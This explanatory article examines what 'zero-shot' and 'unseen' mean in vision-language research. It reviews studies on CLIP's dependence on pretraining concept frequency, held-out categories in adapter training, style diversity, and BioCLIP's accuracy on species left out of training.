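Researchers use "unseen" differently in work on prompt tuning, a way to adapt CLIP to a particular dataset with little computation. The developer replaces the hand-chosen words "a photo of a" with a few lists of numbers, which training adjusts while both encoders stay fixed. *Decoupled Mode Connectivity for Base-to-Novel Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (Marouf, Oublal and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts with only about 2,000 adjustable numbers each.

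The standard test, called base-to-novel generalisation, has three steps:

1. Split each dataset's classes into two halves, called base and novel.
2. Tune the prompt on 16 labelled pictures from each base class.
3. Measure accuracy on the base and novel classes separately, and combine the two figures with the harmonic mean.

Researchers usually run the base-to-novel test on 11 datasets, including ImageNet, Oxford-IIIT Pets and FGVC Aircraft. On ImageNet, 500 of the 1,000 categories count as novel, even though CLIP's developers used all their names as search terms when collecting its training data. Marouf and colleagues accurately describe the novel classes as "absent from the fine-tuning data", since they are absent only from that stage of training.

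Training on the base classes erodes part of CLIP's existing ability to recognise novel ones, so tuning can easily do harm. Marouf and colleagues list a harmonic mean of base and novel accuracy of 71.70% for CLIP with handwritten prompts and 71.66% for CoOp, the first prompt-tuning method, so CoOp gained nothing overall by this measure. *Gram-Anchored Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models via Second-Order Statistics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the best recent results. Its method, which also adjusts each label's embedding according to the general appearance of the picture, reached 85.8% on base classes and 78.1% on novel ones, a harmonic mean of 81.8%.

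The 78.1% is better read as evidence that tuning on half the classes needn't damage recognition of the other half than as accuracy on categories the model had never seen. Marouf and colleagues' own method, for example, trains one prompt for accuracy on the base classes and another to stay close to CLIP's original text embeddings, then blends the results, giving the first a weight of only 20%. Starting from CoOp's prompt, this raised the harmonic mean to 77.2%. Much of the accuracy on novel classes evidently comes from pretraining, and the method works by preserving what the model learned there.

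The harmonic mean also has a narrower meaning here than in generalised zero-shot learning. Models normally choose from separate lists of answers for base and novel classes, so they can't label a picture from a novel class as a base class, whereas SynC labelled most unseen animals as seen ones.

### What each sense guarantees

A zero-shot result guarantees only that the model lacked one kind of help, and which kind depends on how the term is used. A claim about new categories requires the stricter test described in the last row.

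| Sense | Guaranteed to be absent | May still be present |
|---|---|---|
| Class-level zero-shot learning | Labelled pictures of the unseen classes in the dataset's training set | Pictures of those classes in the data used to pretrain the image network, unless somebody has checked |
| Zero-shot transfer | Direct training on the target dataset's labels | Captioned pictures of the same categories, copies of test pictures, and indirect influence through data filtering or repeated testing |
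| Base-to-novel generalisation | Labelled pictures of the novel classes during fine-tuning | Any number of captioned pictures of those classes in pretraining |
| Zero-shot prompting | Worked examples in the prompt | Examples of the same task anywhere in training |
| Held-out category | Examples that the researchers identified and removed from a stated part of the training data | Examples that they missed, and examples in other parts of the training data |

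## Does zero-shot accuracy depend on how often a category appeared in training?

CLIP usually recognises a category better if its training data included more captioned pictures of that category. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured this relationship across 4,029 concepts, 34 models and five pretraining datasets. They concluded that the models' success comes largely from training on the test concepts and doesn't count as zero-shot generalisation. They have strong evidence that accuracy rises with frequency, but much weaker evidence that little of what the models learn transfers to rare categories.

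### Counting concepts in web data

Udandarao and colleagues took their concepts from 27 test datasets: 17 for classification, two for retrieval (matching pictures with captions) and eight for generating pictures from text. The concepts include objects such as "goldfish", actions such as "brushing teeth" and scenes such as "abbey". Of the 34 models, ten were versions of CLIP and 24 were picture generators. The pretraining datasets range from CC-3M, with about 3 million image-text pairs, to LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million pairs from the web.

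They counted the examples of each concept in three steps:

1. Search the captions for the concept. If its name has several words, search for each word separately and keep the captions that contain all of them.
2. Run an image-tagging network, RAM++, on the pictures. It estimates the probability that a picture shows the concept, with the help of a description written by GPT-4. The picture counts if the probability reaches 0.7.
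3. Count the pairs that pass both tests.

The caption "a snake crossing the road at night" passes the first step for the species "night snake", but the image-caption pair counts only if RAM++ also finds a night snake in the picture. A picture of a night snake captioned only with its Latin name doesn't count.

More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the datasets. The same concepts tended to be rare in every dataset, even though different teams had collected and filtered the data differently. Correlations between the datasets' concept frequencies ranged from 0.63 to 0.97. A larger web dataset therefore has more images of most concepts, but largely the same concepts remain rare.

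### What a tenfold increase buys

When Udandarao and colleagues plotted average accuracy against the logarithm of frequency, the points lay roughly on a straight line:

accuracy ≈ constant + gain per tenfold increase × log₁₀(number of examples)

The table shows zero-shot accuracy, in percent, for one CLIP design (ViT-B-16) trained separately on four datasets. The columns group concepts by how many examples of each were counted in the training dataset.

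| Training data | 0 | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 4.3 | 12.0 | 17.2 | 27.5 | 39.2 |
| CC-12M | 16.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 |
| YFCC-15M | 20.8 | 25.1 | 29.7 | 38.7 | 46.0 |
| LAION-400M | 51.8 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 70.7 |

From the second column to the last, each tenfold increase in examples adds an average of about 6 points with LAION-400M and 10 points with CC-12M. At 6 points per tenfold increase, doubling the number of examples adds less than 2 points. Going from 10 to 100 examples takes 90 more, while the same gain from 1,000 takes 9,000 more. "Exponential" in the paper's title refers to this growth in the number of examples needed for each equal gain. The pattern is only approximate, since the last step with LAION-400M adds 9.4 points and the two before it add 5.0 and 4.2.

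The trend also held for retrieval, for different prompts and for two modified versions of CLIP's training method. In models trained on CC-3M and CC-12M, accuracy dipped slightly for the most common concepts. Udandarao and colleagues suggest that many of these are ambiguous words, such as "watch" and "bear", or broad ones, such as "dog".

The evidence from image generators is weaker because the main measure, an automatic score for how attractive an image looks, doesn't show whether the image depicts the right thing. In a more direct test, six people judged Stable Diffusion's headshots of 360 public figures, and the share of good likenesses again rose with the logarithm of frequency in the training data.

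The rows of the table show that accuracy also differs between training datasets for concepts with similar counts. Concepts with 1 to 10 counted examples reach 12% accuracy after training on CC-3M and 52% after training on LAION-400M. Part of this difference may come from examples that the counting procedure missed, since a larger dataset has more of them to miss. It probably also reflects transfer, because the larger dataset has far more pictures of related things. A model that has learned to distinguish hundreds of bird species may need few pictures to learn another.

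### Could something else explain the trend?

Common categories are likely to have more training pictures that closely resemble the test pictures, which could explain their higher accuracy. To test this, Udandarao and colleagues removed 50 million pictures from LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without duplicates, and trained CLIP on the remaining 150 million. Accuracy fell substantially but still rose with category frequency. This control is incomplete because they chose the pictures to remove by their similarity to ImageNet's validation set, while the trend covers 17 classification datasets.

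A second control used models trained on SynthCI-30M, a dataset of 30 million synthetic images and captions with a deliberately different mix of concepts. These models showed the same trend.

The tagger could also create a false trend. If RAM++ and CLIP both have trouble recognising night snakes, the species will get a low count and a low accuracy even if the training data contains many pictures of it. But the trend persisted when Udandarao and colleagues counted mentions in captions alone, so tagger errors can't fully explain it.

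Neither control rules out the possibility that rare categories may also be harder to recognise. Many are bird species or aircraft variants, which are easy to confuse. Separating difficulty from frequency would require training models on different numbers of pictures of the same category.

The counts are least reliable for the rarest concepts. With LAION-400M, accuracy is 51.8% on concepts with no counted examples, practically the same as on those with 1 to 10. One of the zero-count concepts is the red-necked grebe, a widespread water bird that probably appears in at least one captioned photograph among 400 million web pictures, so the 51.8% can't be taken as accuracy on categories absent from training. Udandarao and colleagues left zero-count concepts out of their main plots because the counts are unreliable, though the trend remained when they added them.

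### Averages and individual categories

*What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict these results. CLIP's accuracy on each ImageNet category correlated only weakly with how often that category appeared in training, and the correlation weakened as the training data grew. Ordinary classifiers trained on labels were much more biased towards common categories.

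Both findings can be right, because Udandarao and colleagues averaged accuracy over groups of concepts with similar frequencies, while Wen and colleagues compared individual categories. Suppose three rare categories score 20%, 50% and 80%, and three common ones score 30%, 60% and 90%. The average rises from 50% to 60%, but the best rare category still scores higher than two of the common ones. Frequency can therefore predict the average accuracy of a large group quite well but the accuracy of a single category poorly. Wen and colleagues also looked only at ImageNet's categories, which leave out many of the concepts in Udandarao and colleagues' larger study.

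Wen and colleagues attribute CLIP's relative robustness to uneven category frequencies partly to comparing each picture only with the captions in its batch during training. An ordinary classifier compares every picture with all 1,000 ImageNet categories at every step, whereas the captions in a CLIP batch of 1,024 ImageNet pictures cover only about 600. A rare category therefore competes with any given common one at only some steps. When Wen and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers to choose from a random subset of categories at each step, the bias towards common categories shrank.

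Most of the large CLIP models' remaining errors involved a few very similar categories. More training pictures may not help with some of these, such as ImageNet's separate categories "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

### The Let It Wag! test

To test rare concepts directly, Udandarao and colleagues built a dataset called Let It Wag! from 290 of the least frequent concepts in LAION-400M, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. They collected 130,000 pictures posted after January 2023, to reduce overlap with training data, and checked the labels by hand. Most of the concepts do appear in LAION-400M, with a median count of about 100.

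All 40 CLIP models tested did worse on Let It Wag! than on ImageNet. The paper's main text describes the drop as up to 20 percentage points, but the full results in the appendix show larger drops for 26 models. The table gives accuracy, in percent, for five of the 40, including those with the largest and smallest drops.

| Training data | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet | Let It Wag! | Drop (points) |
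|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonPool | 150 | 57.8 | 21.0 | 36.8 |
| OpenAI's CLIP data | 428 | 75.5 | 45.3 | 30.2 |
| LAION-2B | 151 | 66.6 | 41.8 | 24.8 |
| LAION-2B | 2,540 | 80.1 | 63.5 | 16.6 |
| DataComp-DFN | 986 | 83.4 | 71.9 | 11.5 |

Rarity probably explains only part of the drop. Let It Wag! has fewer categories than ImageNet, which should make it easier, but a high proportion of them are birds, snakes and aircraft that look alike.

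### Rare things and rare names

A familiar object can also have an unfamiliar name. In *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) counted how often concepts appeared in captions, including under synonyms obtained from ChatGPT. They then used the language model Llama 2 to discard captions about something else, such as tiger sharks or Tiger Woods when counting tigers. CLIP's accuracy was below 10% on more than ten ImageNet categories, including the night snake.

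Parashar and colleagues defined rare categories as the least common fifth of each dataset. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M averaged 52.5% on these categories and 65.7% on the rest across nine datasets. A model trained on the larger LAION-2B averaged 58.4% and 68.6%, so the gap narrowed from 13 points to 10.

Replacing each category's name in the prompt with its most common synonym raised average accuracy on rare categories from 52.5% to 56.9%, about twice the gain on the others. For example, "cash machine" became "ATM", which is ten times as frequent in LAION-400M. On a dataset of flowers, overall accuracy rose from 68.0% to 76.6%. The model and the test pictures did not change, so in these cases CLIP could already recognise the object and had failed because the original name was unfamiliar.

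This makes Let It Wag! harder to interpret, because it includes "bank swallow" and "thorn apple". Parashar and colleagues found that the same bird and plant are more common in captions as "sand martin" and "datura", so a low count for a name doesn't always mean the thing itself was rare in training. But on ImageNet, better names raised accuracy on rare categories by only 1 point, from 55.2% to 56.2%, so most of the deficit there has some other cause.

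### Larger models and better sampling

Udandarao and colleagues noted that larger models seem to be closing the gap between Let It Wag! and ImageNet. Among high-capacity models, each additional point on ImageNet goes with 1.58 more points on Let It Wag! The two LAION-2B models in the table are a particularly clear example because they were trained on the same collection. The larger one scores 21.8 points higher on Let It Wag! and 13.5 points higher on ImageNet.

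This is good evidence that frequency doesn't determine a model's accuracy on rare concepts. But it doesn't show that larger models learn rare concepts especially well, because accuracy has more room to rise where it starts lower. Between the same two models, the error rate falls by 37% on Let It Wag! and by 40% on ImageNet, so by that measure size helps about equally with rare and common concepts.

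Developers can also train more often on the rare examples they have. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) introduces a sampling method that does this, called DynamiCS. After training on LAION-400M, a DynamiCS model scored about 6 points higher on Let It Wag! than two baseline models, with similar accuracy on ImageNet and about half as many training samples. The deficit on rare concepts therefore depends partly on how often training repeats an example, as well as on how many examples the dataset contains.

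Parashar and colleagues found similar evidence by training a small additional classifier on 500 pictures per category, all taken from LAION-400M, which CLIP had already trained on. Accuracy on rare ImageNet categories rose from 55.2% to 58.9%. But resampling can't add new pictures. MetaCLIP's developers collected data with a method similar to CLIP's, and more than half of their search queries had fewer than 50 pictures, although the limit was 20,000 per query.

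Accuracy also rises with frequency in GPT-4o, a more general model. *GuessBench* (2025) tested it on guessing what players had built in the game Minecraft. Accuracy, averaged over groups of answers, correlated at 0.77 to 0.85 with how often the answers occurred in a text collection of 2.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). That collection is only a stand-in for GPT-4o's own training data.

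### New combinations of familiar objects

A picture can be new to a model because it combines familiar objects in an unfamiliar way. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) selected test pictures and captions whose objects had all appeared in a model's training data, but never all together. CLIP found the right picture for these captions about as often as for captions with familiar combinations, but did slightly worse at finding the right caption for a picture.

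The frequencies of the individual objects predicted success on the new combinations. Wiedemer and colleagues combined these frequencies using the geometric mean, which for two objects is the square root of the product of their frequencies. If one object appeared 100 times and the other 10,000, the geometric mean is 1,000, much lower than the ordinary average of 5,050, so a single rare object has a large effect. For the best models, the trend flattened as retrieval approached 100%.

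*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) reports a less favourable result. It tested CLIP on artificial pictures that pair an ImageNet object with an accessory. Accuracy rose with how much more often the concepts appeared together in the training data than expected by chance (a correlation of 0.99), and the gap in accuracy was 18%. The different tasks may explain the disagreement. In retrieval, recognising one distinctive object may be enough to find the right picture, whereas an unusual accessory could cause errors when a model has to name a particular object. In either case, counting each concept separately leaves out how often concepts appear together, which can affect accuracy.

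### Removing the pictures most similar to the test

Researchers can also test what CLIP's accuracy depends on by removing part of its training data and retraining it. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) measured how similar two pictures were by the cosine between their CLIP embeddings. On ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of ImageNet categories, CLIP correctly classified 35% of the drawings with no similar training picture and 69% of those with near copies in the training data.

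They then added ImageNet's training pictures to LAION-200M and removed every picture that was more similar to a test picture than anything in ImageNet's training set. As a result, CLIP's closest training match to each test picture was only as similar as that of a network trained on ImageNet. ImageNet-R, in the last column, contains paintings, toys and other depictions of ImageNet categories. Accuracies are in percent.

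| Pictures removed | Number removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Closest to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| Closest to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| Closest to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

The losses are small compared with CLIP's advantage over networks trained only on ImageNet. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimated that such a network would get about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch if it matched CLIP's accuracy on ordinary photographs. CLIP got 44.8% even without the closest matches.

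Udandarao and colleagues saw a much larger loss after removing 50 million pictures, which is consistent with this result because they removed far more than near matches. They removed an average of 1,000 training pictures for each of the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set, which must have included many ordinary pictures of the same categories. The selective method removed only 377,340 pictures for the same validation set, fewer than eight for each test picture. The 2023 paper also tested the cruder method, removing the 50, 100 or 150 million most similar pictures, and accuracy fell much faster than when the same number were removed at random. These results show that CLIP can do without near matches to the test but does much worse without large numbers of broadly similar pictures.

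### Removing drawings and paintings

The selective method still left many drawings in the training data. If a test picture was a sketch of a dog, the method removed the most similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of cats and other things. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, estimated that at least 6.4% of the data left after the largest removal in the table, more than 11 million pictures, consisted of drawings, paintings and similar images.

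They therefore tried to remove the whole style. They labelled thousands of pictures by hand, trained a classifier to tell photographs from drawings and paintings, and used it to select 57 million photographs from LAION-200M. They also removed pictures in the wrong style from the test sets. The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, of CLIP models, each trained on 57 million pictures.

| Training pictures | Photographs | Drawings and paintings |
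|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by drawings and paintings | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random selection from LAION-200M | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Removing drawings and paintings from the training data cut accuracy on them by more than half and slightly raised accuracy on photographs. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million pictures, so adding photographs didn't reduce it. Much of CLIP's apparent robustness to new styles came from training on those styles.

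This was a covariate shift, because the photographs could still show the same categories as the drawings, so the experiment doesn't measure accuracy on new categories. There was some transfer between styles, since models that had trained on more photographs needed far fewer drawings and paintings to reach a given accuracy on them.

### Does varied training data help?

Alex Fang, Ilharco and colleagues traced CLIP's robustness to its training data in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022). They compared several possible causes, including captions, the contrastive loss and dataset size, and found that these mattered much less than which pictures the model trained on. They used ImageNet-Captions, which adds the original Flickr text to ImageNet pictures, to train with either captions or labels on the same pictures. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann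 and colleagues point out that the result didn't identify which property of the data was responsible, though later papers often cite it as showing the value of diverse data.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested the effect of style diversity directly by training CLIP models on controlled mixtures of image styles. All the models were trained on photographs of the test categories. The table shows their accuracy, in percent, on sketches of those categories.

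| Training data | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5 |
| Photographs and other styles, but no added sketches | 30.1 |
| The same, with sketches of some other possible answers | 28.1 |
| The same, with sketches of categories that aren't possible answers | 36.9 |
| The same styles, with sketches of the test categories too | 44.3 |

Training on clip art, paintings and other styles closed a little over 40% of the gap between the first row and the last. This variety therefore helped with a style missing from training, but less than examples of that style did. On very rough doodles, the models failed even after training on varied styles.

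Training on sketches of some of the other possible answers slightly reduced accuracy on the test categories. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model learns a shortcut in which it tends to assign any sketch to one of the categories it saw sketches of in training. This resembles the bias towards seen classes in generalised zero-shot learning. Training on sketches of categories outside the list of answers, which did not allow this shortcut, raised accuracy to 36.9%.

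## What happens when categories are deliberately left out of training?

To test whether a model can name a category it never trained on, researchers can remove that category from the training data. This is a cleaner test than counting captions, which can't prove that a category was absent from hundreds of millions of web pictures. Because training every part of a large model from scratch is expensive, researchers usually remove the category from only one stage of training. The meaning of a result therefore depends on which part of the model was trained without the category.

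### Removing zebras from the paired data

Many models that describe pictures have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a few hundred embeddings, one for each small patch. An adapter, also called a projection layer, converts each embedding into the kind of vector the language model uses for words. The language model then uses these vectors and the user's question to write an answer. Developers usually start with a pretrained encoder and language model, and train the adapter on pictures paired with text.

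In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether a vision-language model can name a category that its image encoder and language model have each already learned but that the paired data omits. Their small experiments omitted zebra, banana, pizza, umbrella and toothbrush. The image encoder had been trained on all five as labelled ImageNet classes, and the language model was GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The researchers kept both fixed and trained an adapter on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions. From this data they deleted every pair whose caption contained one of the five names. They also deleted any picture that CLIP rated as similar to a phrase such as "a photo of a zebra", in case a caption had called a zebra a giraffe.

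The researchers built one system that writes captions and another that, like CLIP, matches pictures with text. They then repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 and 15 categories, leaving out five at a time. They replaced LLaVA's usual image encoder, CLIP, with a network trained only to classify ImageNet pictures, because CLIP had already learned to match pictures with words. Here the paired data also trained a small set of additional weights in the language model, so those weights were trained without the omitted categories too. The language model still recognised those categories when questioned afterwards in text alone.

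The table shows how often, in percent, each system named the left-out categories in about 100 pictures of each.

| System | Trained without the categories | Trained on all the data |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pictures with text (210 million parameters) | 3.8 | 81.0 |
| Writing captions (210 million parameters) | 1.2 | 84.0 |
| LLaVA (7 billion parameters) | 21.5 | 87.3 |

The figures are imprecise because there are so few categories. The 95% interval is 47% to 99% for the matching system trained on all the data, and 0.2% to 9.2% for the system trained without the categories. These intervals don't overlap, so there is little doubt that removing the categories caused a large fall.

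The large model's mistakes were often close to the right answer. It described a pizza as a "large, round pie with a crust", an umbrella as a kite and a zebra as a "black and white striped giraffe". The adapter had evidently passed on the zebra's stripes and general shape, but the language model didn't combine them into "zebra".

Leaked examples are a more likely explanation for the large model's 21.5% than guessing. A description of a bathroom is likely to mention a toothbrush whether or not one is visible, but the model still got 19.6% when Gideoni and colleagues asked it to name only the main object in a few words. Their filter had at first removed "toothbrush" but not "tooth brush", and the roughly 20 pairs it missed made the model name toothbrushes much more often. A stricter picture filter roughly halved the large model's accuracy, which fits with leakage, but it probably also removed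 pictures of similar things that might have helped the model.

### Do pictures and words have different structures?

Gideoni and colleagues attribute the failure to misalignment, meaning that the relations among picture embeddings differ from those among word embeddings. They compare the adapter to a translation between languages. Earlier research found that a simple map fitted to some pairs of English and Spanish words also translates other words, because the two languages' embeddings have a similar structure. Without that similarity, the map would work like a dictionary and translate only the words it was fitted to.

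The simplest adapter is a linear map, which multiplies its input by a fixed table of weights. Gideoni and colleagues prove that a linear map can send every picture embedding exactly to its word embedding only if every weighted sum that equals zero for the pictures also equals zero for the words. If zebra equals horse plus stripes among the pictures, the same must hold among the words. Here is an example in two dimensions in which it doesn't:

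| | Picture embedding | Word embedding | Where the map sends the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Stripes | (0, 1) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Zebra (left out) | (2, 1) | (4, 1) | (1, 3) |

The map fits horse and stripes perfectly, but it sends the zebra to (1, 3), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.54 with the word "zebra". If the word "giraffe" lies at (1, 2), its similarity to that point is 0.99, and the system labels the zebra "giraffe".

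Two measurements suggest that real embeddings differ in this way. The first compared the similarity of pairs of COCO pictures with the similarity of their captions. The typical disagreement between a vision model and a text model was 3.3 times that between two text models, while the disagreement between two vision models was 1.3 times that between two text models. For example, two photographs of birds on branches had almost identical captions (similarity 0.97) but unrelated picture embeddings (−0.06).

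The second measurement used 15,455 analogies such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK". For each one, Gideoni and colleagues used the concepts' embeddings to compute France minus Paris plus London, then checked whether the UK was among the ten nearest of 746 concepts. For vision models, they averaged the embeddings of several photographs of each concept. Text models succeeded more than 75% of the time, and vision models less than 45%.

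This is good evidence that no linear map can match pictures and words exactly, but to name a zebra, the map only has to send its picture closer to "zebra" than to any other word. Many of the analogies also involve countries and cities, which are hard to photograph, so they provide little evidence about easily photographed things like zebras and pizzas.

Gideoni and colleagues argue that a more powerful adapter can't solve the problem, because it can't recover information that one side lacks. The word "green" in a caption, for example, doesn't specify the shade. In their small captioning experiments, the linear adapter named the missing categories 1.2% of the time, and two more complex ones did only slightly better, at 2.0% and 2.2%. But lost information is an odd explanation for these failures, since the image encoder could classify zebras and the language model could identify one from a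 description. A simpler possibility is that many different adapters fit the training categories equally well, and nothing in training favoured one that also works for zebras.

In another experiment, Gideoni and colleagues trained 37 LLaVA models with different image encoders. Models whose image embeddings were better aligned with the language model's tended to do better on four tests that these models often fail, such as counting the legs of a three-legged chicken. On two tests of reasoning, the correlation between alignment and performance was close to zero. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that improving the alignment would reduce the failures.

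### Choosing among labels the adapter never trained on

Jung, Yu and Shim (2025), in *Prompt the Unseen*, reached a much more favourable result with a similar design. They connected CLIP's image encoder to the 3-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.2 and trained only a linear adapter. Their data came from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people have boxed and labelled objects. The adapter trained on about 700,000 boxes from 1,780 classes, while another 1,246 classes never appeared as answers. To keep the two groups apart in meaning, they sorted the labels into two clusters by their text embeddings.

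In the test, the model received a picture, the position of a box and four possible labels, and the label with the lowest loss counted as its answer. It chose correctly 84.2% of the time for seen classes and 74.2% for unseen ones. Jung and colleagues dropped classes with fewer than 20 examples, which left 468 of the 1,246 classes in the unseen test.

Random guessing would score 25%, which inflates both figures. If the model guessed at random whenever it could not identify the answer, it would have identified about 79% of the answers for seen classes and 66% for unseen ones. Even 66% is high for labels the adapter had never trained on.

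CLIP's training captions probably contained many of the unseen labels, which include "beach", "boat" and "clock". Jung and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with three encoders trained without captions. Accuracies are in percent.

| Image encoder | What it trained on | Seen classes | Unseen classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Pictures with captions | 84.2 | 74.2 |
| DINOv2 | Unlabelled pictures | 84.2 | 72.7 |
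| ViT | Pictures with class labels | 78.8 | 68.9 |
| MAE | Unlabelled pictures | 77.3 | 66.9 |

The DINOv2 result is perhaps the most informative. DINOv2 was trained without any text, so the adapter had to learn the whole connection between images and language from the 1,780 seen classes. It still reached 72.7% on the unseen classes, which is hard to explain unless image and word embeddings share a good deal of structure.

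The result also held on OpenImages, a separate collection of photographs, with 68.7% accuracy on 269 classes. A smaller language model, Qwen3-0.6B (600 million parameters), did worse, with 74.9% accuracy on seen classes and 59.4% on unseen ones.

Jung and colleagues also examined how the language model processes the converted patches. Each of its 28 layers compares its input with 8,192 stored patterns. When a pattern matches, the layer adds that pattern's list of numbers, which makes certain next words more probable. One pattern responded mainly to boxes labelled "beach", "shore" and "ocean", and it made the word "beach" more probable even though "beach" was an unseen label. In the later layers, the words made more probable by the strongest matches resembled the correct label more than chance would predict, for both seen and unseen classes. The language model had learned these patterns from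 text, so the adapter was evidently converting some unseen objects into a form that the patterns could match.

### Why the two results differ

Accuracies of 74.2% and 3.8% are compatible because they come from different tests. Suppose an adapter trained without zebras makes "giraffe" the most probable name for a picture of a zebra and "zebra" the second most probable, with "beach", "clock" and "boat" far behind. The model would wrongly answer "giraffe" if it had to name the animal freely, but would correctly answer "zebra" if it had to choose between zebra, beach, clock and boat, because giraffe is not an option. If this happened with every picture, the model would score 0% when naming freely and 100% when choosing from a list.

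The source of the wrong answers probably matters most. Jung and colleagues drew all three wrong answers from the same group of labels as the correct one, so an unseen label never had to compete with a label from training. In the tests by Gideoni and colleagues, unseen labels always competed with training labels. Results were poor both with free naming and when their matching system chose from a list of 1,000 names that included familiar categories. This looks like the seen-class bias that made older zero-shot systems label zebras as horses. That explanation is an inference, since neither team gave the same model both tests.

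A multiple-choice question is also easier when its wrong answers are picked at random. An adapter that conveys only "some kind of animal" provides enough information to choose "zebra" over "clock", but not over "donkey".

The variety of the training data may also contribute to the difference between the two studies. Jung and colleagues tested the effect of variety by shrinking their dataset, either dropping whole classes or keeping every class with fewer examples of each. At every size from 50% to 1% of the data, keeping all the classes gave better accuracy on unseen classes. The small adapters of Gideoni and colleagues probably had fewer categories to learn from, because COCO's annotations cover only 80 types of object, although its captions mention others. Nobody has tested how much of the difference this explains.

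The choice of image encoder can't explain much of the difference between Jung and colleagues' results and those of Gideoni and colleagues. When Jung and colleagues replaced CLIP with a network trained on class labels, the same general type that Gideoni and colleagues used, their score on unseen classes fell by only about five points.

The test by Gideoni and colleagues is stricter in two other ways. They removed pictures of the missing categories as well as the names. Jung and colleagues withheld only the labels, so tables and clocks must still have appeared in the background of many of their training pictures. Gideoni and colleagues also compared results on the same categories with and without training on them, whereas the 10-point gap found by Jung and colleagues is between different classes, some of which may simply be easier to recognise.

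An adapter probably conveys quite a lot about a category missing from its training, but often not enough for the correct name to score higher than the name of a category it was trained on. Results may be better if the encoder's output already matches the text representations. *T-REN* (Khosla, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2026) added a small module to an encoder pretrained to match pictures with text, and trained the module to label regions of pictures. Five of the 150 categories in one test, including "conveyor belt" and "arcade machine", happened to be absent from the module's training. The module still labelled them better than the original encoder did, with the other categories available as answers. Five categories are too few to support a general conclusion, and the module only had to preserve and refine an existing match.

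### Species missing from training

In *BioCLIP*, Stevens, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test using species, whose names are more informative. They built the model of the same name by continuing to train OpenAI's CLIP on TreeOfLife-10M, a collection of 10.4 million pictures covering about 454,000 species and other groups of organisms. Before training, they removed 400 species from the collection that are threatened, near threatened or extinct in the wild, and they later tested BioCLIP on 30 pictures of each. Choosing among all 400 names, BioCLIP was right 38.0% of the time, compared with 31.8% for the original CLIP and 0.25% by chance.

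The 31.8% shows that these species weren't entirely new to the model. Some had probably appeared in CLIP's original training data, which wasn't filtered to exclude them. Comparing the two models is still informative, because the 400 species were removed from the additional training data. Any improvement should therefore come from learning about other species, unless some pictures remained under an outdated or misspelled name.

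BioCLIP trained on several kinds of name, including the full classification from kingdom to species. The type of name used in the test made a large difference to its accuracy on the 400 species:

| Type of name | Example | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Common | black-billed magpie | 31.6 |
| Scientific | *Pica hudsonia* | 30.1 |
| Full classification | Animalia Chordata Aves Passeriformes Corvidae *Pica hudsonia* | 34.1 |
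| Full classification with common name | Both of the above | 38.0 |

BioCLIP did no better than CLIP when it was given only common names, which Stevens and colleagues used by default when testing CLIP. Its advantage in naming new species therefore seems to depend on the longer names, which include the full classification. A model that has never trained on a particular magpie species may have trained on other members of its genus, *Pica*, and its family, Corvidae. The classification places the new species near these relatives, so it serves as a short description, rather like the attribute tables in older zero-shot methods.

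The additional training improved the picture embeddings more than it improved naming. When Stevens and colleagues supplied one labelled picture of each of the 400 species and gave each remaining picture the label of the nearest one, BioCLIP classified 44.9% correctly and CLIP 28.5%. With five labelled pictures per species, the figures were 65.7% and 46.0%. Training on other species evidently helped the encoder detect differences that also separate new species, but a species' name often doesn't specify what those differences are.

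The variety of the training data mattered here too. A model trained on 2.7 million pictures of 10,000 species reached 21.3% accuracy on the 400 rare species, lower than CLIP scored without additional training. A model trained on a million randomly chosen pictures from the more varied TreeOfLife-10M reached 30.9%.

The successor, BioCLIP 2 (Gu, Stevens and colleagues, 2025), scores 76.8% on the same test pictures, but this figure shouldn't count as accuracy on unseen species. Gu and colleagues describe removing copies of test pictures from the new training collection of 214 million pictures, which is a much weaker precaution than removing the species. They also report that the collection covers 77.1% of threatened species, so it probably includes other pictures of many of the 400 species.

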